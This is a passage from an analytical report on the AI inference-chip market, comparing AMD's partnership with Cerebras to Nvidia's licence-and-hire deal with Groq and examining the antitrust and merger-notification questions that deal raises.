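|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $82.8 million | $110.6 million | $193.4 million |
| Second quarter | $126.0 million | $54.1 million | $180.1 million |
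| Third quarter | $141.9 million | $68.9 million | $210.8 million |

Cloud services rose from 43% of Cerebras's revenue to 67% in half a year. The company increasingly keeps its machines and sells their output, which gives it more control over customers but requires far more money for buildings and equipment. It spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, more than its total revenue.

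News outlets disagreed about Cerebras's third quarter. 24/7 Wall St. compared its revenue of $210.8 million with a forecast of $214.7 million and called it a narrow miss. Wheatley compared the same forecast with Cerebras's "core" revenue of $230.9 million and called it a clear success. Core revenue adds back the cost of customer warrants and leaves out about $16 million of data-centre costs that Cerebras passes on to customers. It is a useful measure of how much customers buy, but the warrants are a cost to shareholders, so the lower figure better measures what Cerebras earns.

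Cerebras expects core revenue of $310 to $330 million in the fourth quarter and wants to triple its revenue in 2027. It had about $8.6 billion of cash and short-term investments in June, including some restricted cash. It doesn't urgently need AMD's money, although in November it was looking at further ways to finance its growth.

### The advantages of being able to leave

AMD lacks control, but it can change partners more cheaply than Nvidia can replace Groq's technology. Dyer and colleagues recommend alliances under high uncertainty for this reason. Their example is Bristol-Myers Squibb, which in 2001 bought a fifth of the biotech company ImClone for $1 billion instead of all of it for $5 billion. When US regulators refused to review ImClone's main drug, Bristol-Myers faced a loss of about $650 million instead of $3.5 billion. But the regulators approved the drug in 2004, and Eli Lilly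 paid about $6.5 billion for ImClone in 2008, so the smaller stake also limited Bristol-Myers's later gain.

Inference hardware is at least as uncertain. Nvidia effectively dropped the Rubin CPX, its planned prefill chip, within about six months of presenting it. New models with much smaller KV caches could make HBM-based GPUs fast enough for more customers, or they could let one wafer serve far more users, so nobody knows which design will look best in 2029. If demand for SRAM-based chips falls, AMD loses a customer, while Nvidia may have to write off much of what it paid.

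Nvidia can probably accept that risk because it can afford the loss, and Groq's engineers can work on other chips if the LPU fails. Buying Cerebras would have been a much larger risk for AMD.

AMD's freedom to leave is less valuable because Cerebras is just as free to leave. Cerebras can choose among AMD, Amazon and Nvidia for prefill, while AMD has announced only one partner for fast decode. That gives Cerebras the stronger position in any negotiation over the joint service's profits. But AMD has little reason to accept a bad deal while demand is high, because it can sell its GPUs elsewhere at full price.

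The partnership therefore works best with the simple split the companies use now. If customers came to prefer systems that divide every layer between two kinds of chip, AMD would need a partner to adapt its own processor, links and low-level software to AMD's GPUs. Cerebras would have little reason to do this for AMD, one of three suppliers, unless AMD paid for the work or guaranteed large orders.

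## How each route affects competition

AMD and Cerebras are both free to work with other companies, so customers can combine Cerebras's wafers with chips from several makers. About 90% of Groq's staff, by contrast, now work for Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Critics argue that the Groq deal hurt customers because Nvidia already controlled most of the market and Groq's chips could have taken some of its share. Nvidia obtained those chips, and the people behind them, through a structure that usually escapes merger review.

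### The senators' letter

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote in a March 19, 2026 letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They put Nvidia's share of high-end data-centre GPUs at roughly 90%. They also argued that the non-exclusive licence is worth little to anyone else, because the engineers who would improve the technology now work for Nvidia.

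The senators asked why Nvidia had licensed the technology instead of buying the company, and whether it had done so to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They also asked what percentage of Groq's workforce would move, who would own the LPU designs and whether other companies could still license them. They set an April 3 deadline for answers, but Nvidia does not appear to have published a reply.

Some of the letter's evidence that Groq was a threat is weak, such as Groq's own claim of up to ten times the energy efficiency of GPUs and a Groq investor's statement that the chips were faster and cheaper than anything from Nvidia. A stronger point is that OpenAI had reportedly considered Groq's chips for some inference work until the Nvidia deal ended the talks, which suggests that a very large customer saw Groq as an alternative to Nvidia for at least part of its work. In February, OpenAI agreed to use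 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. But it had also signed its 750-megawatt contract with Cerebras in January, so it still had another supplier of very fast inference.

### When US law requires notice

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large acquisition. They must then generally wait 30 days, as Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026) explains. The minimum deal size for notification was $126.4 million when Nvidia and Groq announced their deal, and it rose to $133.9 million in February 2026. Nvidia's recorded price of $17 billion was far above both figures.

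Whether a deal must be filed also depends on the type of transaction. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) says that voting shares, assets and stakes in businesses that are not corporations count towards the filing threshold. Nvidia bought no shares in Groq, and hiring people doesn't count as buying an asset, so only the licence could count.

FTC staff treat a licence as an asset only if it bars everyone else, including the owner, from using the technology. An exchange published by the FTC (2009) concerned a drug company that was about to receive exclusive rights to sell a product in the United States, while the product's owner would keep the right to manufacture it. The staff agreed with the company's lawyer that the company therefore didn't have to file a notice for the licence. Groq's licence to Nvidia is much less exclusive, since Groq can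 still use its designs and license them to others.

Such staff opinions are informal and don't bind the Commission, which can also change the rules. In 2013 the FTC changed them for the drug industry, so a licence transferring all commercially significant rights now needs a notice even if the owner keeps some manufacturing rights. The change didn't affect chips or non-exclusive licences.

Warren and Blumenthal rely on a different rule, which requires the agencies to disregard any device that companies use to avoid their obligations and to look at the substance of the deal. In substance, the deal does resemble an acquisition, because Groq's shareholders received a payment for each share and Nvidia's accountants treated the deal as the purchase of a business. But the HSR rules use a different definition from the accounting one, so Nvidia's accounts don't settle the question.

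Proving the purpose would be harder. Nvidia could argue that it wanted Groq's engineers quickly. But a merger takes longer partly because of the review, so a wish for speed is hard to distinguish from a wish to avoid scrutiny. The outcome would probably depend on internal documents.

The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* argues that regulators may struggle because antitrust law generally focuses on control of a company, which a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer. Still, US law prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially reduce competition, whether or not the companies had to report them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review*, antitrust agencies can challenge completed mergers, including those below the reporting thresholds, but rarely do.

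### How authorities treated earlier deals

Licence-and-hire deals became common in AI in 2024. The table lists the best-known ones, with reported prices except for Groq's.

| Date | Buyer and startup | Price | Known official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | UK cleared it, EU dropped its case, FTC made inquiries |
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | Not disclosed | FTC asked for information |
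| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Justice Department made inquiries |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | None |
| September 2025 | Nvidia and Enfabrica | Over $900 million | None |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | $17 billion | Justice Department investigation |
| August 2026 | Nvidia and Poolside | $6 billion | None |

No authority appears to have blocked or reversed any of these deals. The most instructive case is Inflection, an AI model developer that lost most of its team to Microsoft. In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the hiring and the licence together counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

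The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger, but it closed its case that month. The EU's highest court had just ruled that the Commission couldn't review a deal at the request of countries that had no power to review it themselves, and the countries that had asked it to review the Inflection deal withdrew their requests. The Next Web suggests that European rules may have a gap because neither a licence nor a round of hiring is a merger on its own, but the Inflection case suggests that authorities can consider the two together. The larger obstacle in Europe is probably the notification thresholds, because they depend mostly on sales and a young chip company may have few sales there.

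Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Commission published a draft overhaul of its merger guidelines, the first in two decades. Guidelines can change how the Commission judges a merger, but they can't expand its jurisdiction.

Nvidia has also used the Groq deal's structure with other companies. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* counts Nvidia's deal with Poolside, which develops AI models for programming, as the third of this kind. Poolside kept its three founders. Nvidia offered jobs to 109 other employees and agreed to invest $1 billion in the remaining company. That probably leaves Poolside more able to compete than Groq, which lost its founder and nearly all its staff.

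### What regulators have done about Groq

The Justice Department began investigating soon after the December announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). It is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The New York Times, whose September 9 article Reuters summarised, expected a fine at most and thought the department was unlikely to try to reverse the deal. Nvidia responded that the Groq story showed the American system promoting innovation and benefiting consumers. The department had announced no result by early December, and no foreign authority appears to have opened a case.

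A fine for a missing notice would be small. The maximum is $53,088 per day at the 2025 rate, or about $18.4 million from the announcement to December 5, 2026. Nvidia earned that much in less than 40 minutes at its October-quarter rate of profit. A finding that the deal's structure requires a notice would be a larger deterrent, because Nvidia's next deal of this kind would then face a review before it closed.

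The FTC was considering such a change. In February, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), who included Groq among their examples, noted that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had promised in January to investigate these deals. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued with the Justice Department in March, describes unreported deals that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies asked whether their rules adequately cover licences and mass hiring, and accepted comments until May 26.

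Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* that the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting. Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that companies no longer needed clever structures because his agency would treat them fairly. But Nvidia had some reason to be wary of a review. In December 2021, the FTC sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up the deal two months later.

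A new rule would be difficult to write. Davis Polk warns in *Antitrust agencies request public comment new changes HSR form and reporting* (2026) that a broad definition could require notices for many ordinary licences. The rule could instead require a notice only when a company licenses a startup's main technology and also hires more than half its staff within a year. This would have covered the Groq deal, but companies could avoid it by hiring just under half.

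### Whether Groq was a serious competitor

Even if the deal counted as a merger, the government would have to show that it was likely to harm competition. The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines contain a simple test based on market shares. They presume harm if the combined company has more than 30% of the market and the deal raises a measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, by more than 100 points. The index is the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in per cent, so a merger of companies with shares a and b raises it by

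(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2 × a × b

With Nvidia at 90% of the market, buying a competitor with a share of only 0.56% would raise the index by 100 points. Groq was probably smaller than that. In mid-2025 it reportedly cut its revenue forecast for the year from more than $2 billion to about $500 million. If Nvidia's $215.9 billion of annual revenue represents 90% of the market, Groq had about 0.2%, and the deal raised the index by around 40 points.

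A narrower market doesn't produce a presumption either. If it contains only SRAM-based chips, Groq's share was much larger, but Nvidia had no such product, so the deal doesn't increase concentration. The case against the deal has to rest on what Groq might have become, which the guidelines also allow the agencies to consider, particularly when the buyer is already dominant.

Before the deal, Groq seemed unlikely to take a large share of Nvidia's GPU business. Its second chip had failed, so it was still relying on a design from 2020, and Patel and colleagues doubt that its chips could serve tokens economically at scale without GPUs.

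The third chip, the LP30, makes Groq look stronger. Nvidia had no part in its design, and the chip was in full production eight months after the deal. Groq had just raised $750 million, so it might have launched the same chip as an independent company in 2026 or 2027. To serve very large models economically, it would probably have needed a GPU maker as a partner, and AMD would have been an obvious choice. The most plausible loss to competition is therefore a supplier that AMD, Intel or a cloud company could have worked with, much as AMD now works with Cerebras.

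Those companies could still ask Groq for a licence, but none has announced one. A licensee would start with the existing designs while Nvidia moves on to the LP35 and LP40. The non-exclusive wording supports Nvidia's legal position but seems to have helped its competitors little so far.

### Was it a killer acquisition?

A dominant company can buy a potential rival to shut down its product. The best-known evidence of this comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects started by more than 4,000 companies. They compared acquired projects whose buyer already had a drug for the same type of illness that worked in the same way with acquired projects whose buyer did not.

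Buyers with an overlapping drug were about 23% less likely to continue the project, and the difference was larger when the buyer faced little existing competition. An estimated 5.3% to 7.4% of all acquisitions in the study's sample were killer acquisitions. These were especially common just below the size at which US law requires companies to notify regulators of a deal.

Suppose a new drug would earn $80 million and cost $30 million to finish. An independent company would finish it and gain $50 million. But if $60 million of those earnings would come from customers switching from the existing drug of a company that bought the project, the buyer would gain only $20 million in new earnings. That is less than the cost of finishing the drug, so the buyer would drop the project.

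The Groq deal has two of the warning signs in the study, a dominant buyer and a transaction that avoids the usual review. But Nvidia brought the product to market, so the deal does not meet the main criterion for a killer acquisition. Nvidia's incentives also differ from those of the drug company in the example. Customers normally buy LPX racks together with Nvidia's GPU racks, so an LPX sale can increase GPU sales instead of replacing them.

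Ferguson told MLex that killer acquisitions are hard to identify in AI because companies more often buy technology to improve their own products. He was talking about language model makers, which compete fiercely. Nvidia faces much less competition in chips, so his argument applies less well to its deals.

A deal can reduce competition even if the buyer develops the product it acquires. The economists Cristina Caffarra, Gregory Crawford and Tommaso Valletti call a deal a "reverse killer acquisition" when the buyer would otherwise have built a similar product itself. Nvidia had the money and the engineers to design an SRAM-based chip. If it had done so, customers might eventually have had both Nvidia's chip and Groq's to choose from. But they would have waited years longer for Nvidia's, and Groq might have failed in the meantime.

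Nvidia could also harm competition through how it sells the LPX. A customer with AMD's GPUs can't easily add an LPX rack. Warren and Blumenthal point out that authorities have investigated Nvidia over bundling its chips with its software. If Nvidia discounted LPX racks only for customers who also bought its GPUs, competitors would find it harder to sell either kind of chip. There is no public evidence that Nvidia does this, but it hasn't published LPX prices.

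### Whether partnering keeps the market open

Cerebras is still independent after its agreement with AMD and also works with Amazon and Nvidia, so AMD's competitors lost nothing when AMD signed. After Nvidia's deal with Groq, competitors that had hoped to work with Groq could no longer work with most of its engineers.

The joint service could still favour AMD's hardware. Cerebras decides which GPUs process prompts in its own cloud, and it may tune its software for the GPUs it has the most of. But the prefill–decode split is simple enough that another company can work with Cerebras's wafers without redesigning its own chips. If Cerebras publishes how the cache transfer works, any advantage for AMD should be small and temporary.

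The December agreement with Nvidia is a bigger concern. If Cerebras adopts NVLink Fusion and customers come to prefer systems that split each layer between GPUs and wafers, Nvidia could have the best connections to both leading SRAM-based designs without owning Cerebras.

Partners can also merge later. A company that wanted to buy Cerebras would have to acquire its shares, and Cerebras is large enough that the deal would require notifying regulators first. They would then have time to object, which they didn't have with Groq. AMD's purchase of Xilinx closed more than 15 months after it was announced, partly because authorities in several countries had to approve it.

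In late 2025, Intel reportedly discussed buying the AI chip startup SambaNova for about $1.6 billion, but the talks ended without a deal. In February 2026, Intel instead joined a funding round for SambaNova, and the companies announced a multiyear collaboration. This left Intel in a position similar to AMD's, with a minority stake and a technical partnership, though SambaNova is worth much less than Cerebras.

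### Other suppliers of fast decode

In the joint design that Intel and SambaNova described in April 2026, GPUs process the prompt, SambaNova's chips generate the answer, and Intel's server processors run the tools that an AI agent uses. SambaNova relies less on SRAM than Groq or Cerebras does. Its SN40L chip, one generation older than the chip it announced in February, has 520 MB of SRAM, 64 GB of HBM and up to 1.5 TB of ordinary DRAM. A few chips can therefore hold a very large model, but most of the weights have to come from memory slower than SRAM.

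The startup d-Matrix takes an approach closer to Groq's. The large cloud companies also design their own chips, most of which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The figures in this table are the companies' specifications.

| Product | Main fast memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | How customers get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Matrix Corsair card | SRAM | 2 GB | 150 TB/s | Buy it |
| Google Ironwood | HBM | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | Mainly rent it from Google |
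| Amazon Trainium 3 | HBM | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | Rent it from Amazon |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | HBM | 216 GB | 7 TB/s | Use services that Microsoft runs on it |

A Corsair card, which contains several chips, has the same bandwidth as one LP30 and four times the SRAM. Holding the 500 GB of weights in a trillion-parameter model entirely in SRAM would take 250 cards or 1,000 LP30s. Each card also carries up to 256 GB of ordinary DRAM for data that doesn't fit in SRAM. Corsair is therefore a plausible substitute for Groq's chip on paper, but d-Matrix has yet to show that it can supply and run such systems on the scale of Cerebras or Nvidia.

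The cloud companies' chips compete at lower speeds. One of these chips could run a model that reads 16 GB of active weights for each token at no more than about 300 to 460 tokens per second. Dividing the work among many chips raises the limit, as it does with GPUs. Most customers don't need anything faster, so these chips probably put more pressure on Nvidia's ordinary GPU business than on the LPX.

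Taalas, another startup, goes further than any SRAM-based design by building a model's weights permanently into the chip's circuits. In February 2026 it reported about 17,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. However, switching to a different base model requires new chips. That is a serious limitation while the best models change every few months, but it may be acceptable for a company that uses the same small model for years.

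Some suppliers may not stay independent. In September, The Next Web reported that Nvidia was in talks with Rebellions, a Korean maker of inference chips. An investment might simply help Rebellions grow, but another licence-and-hire deal would remove one more possible partner for AMD, Intel and the cloud companies.

### What buyers can choose and what they pay

Developers who buy tokens have the most freedom. They can usually switch providers for an open model with small software changes, and they don't need to know which chips a provider uses. Companies that want their own machines can choose Cerebras, d-Matrix or SambaNova instead of the LPX, but moving a model to an unfamiliar chip takes engineering work, and the supplier may not survive.

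There are few proven options for running large models at the highest speeds. A buyer who needs about a thousand tokens per second from a model the size of Kimi K2.6 can choose Cerebras based on a public test, but would still have to rely mainly on suppliers' claims for the alternatives.

Prices don't yet show whether the Groq deal harmed buyers. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% is consistent with weak competition, but it was already that high before the deal. The small drop Nvidia expects could easily come from higher memory costs. Cerebras's much lower margin reflects its rented data centres and rapid expansion as well as its prices.

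Token prices are even harder to interpret because they fall quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was typically falling by a factor of 50 per year, though the rate varied enormously between tasks. At that rate, prices drop by about 28% a month, which would cancel out a 10% increase caused by the Groq deal in about nine days.

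A better test would compare what providers charge for the same model at the same speed, and what Nvidia charges for an LPX rack with and without its GPUs. The Justice Department can demand the rack prices from Nvidia, but outside researchers can't.
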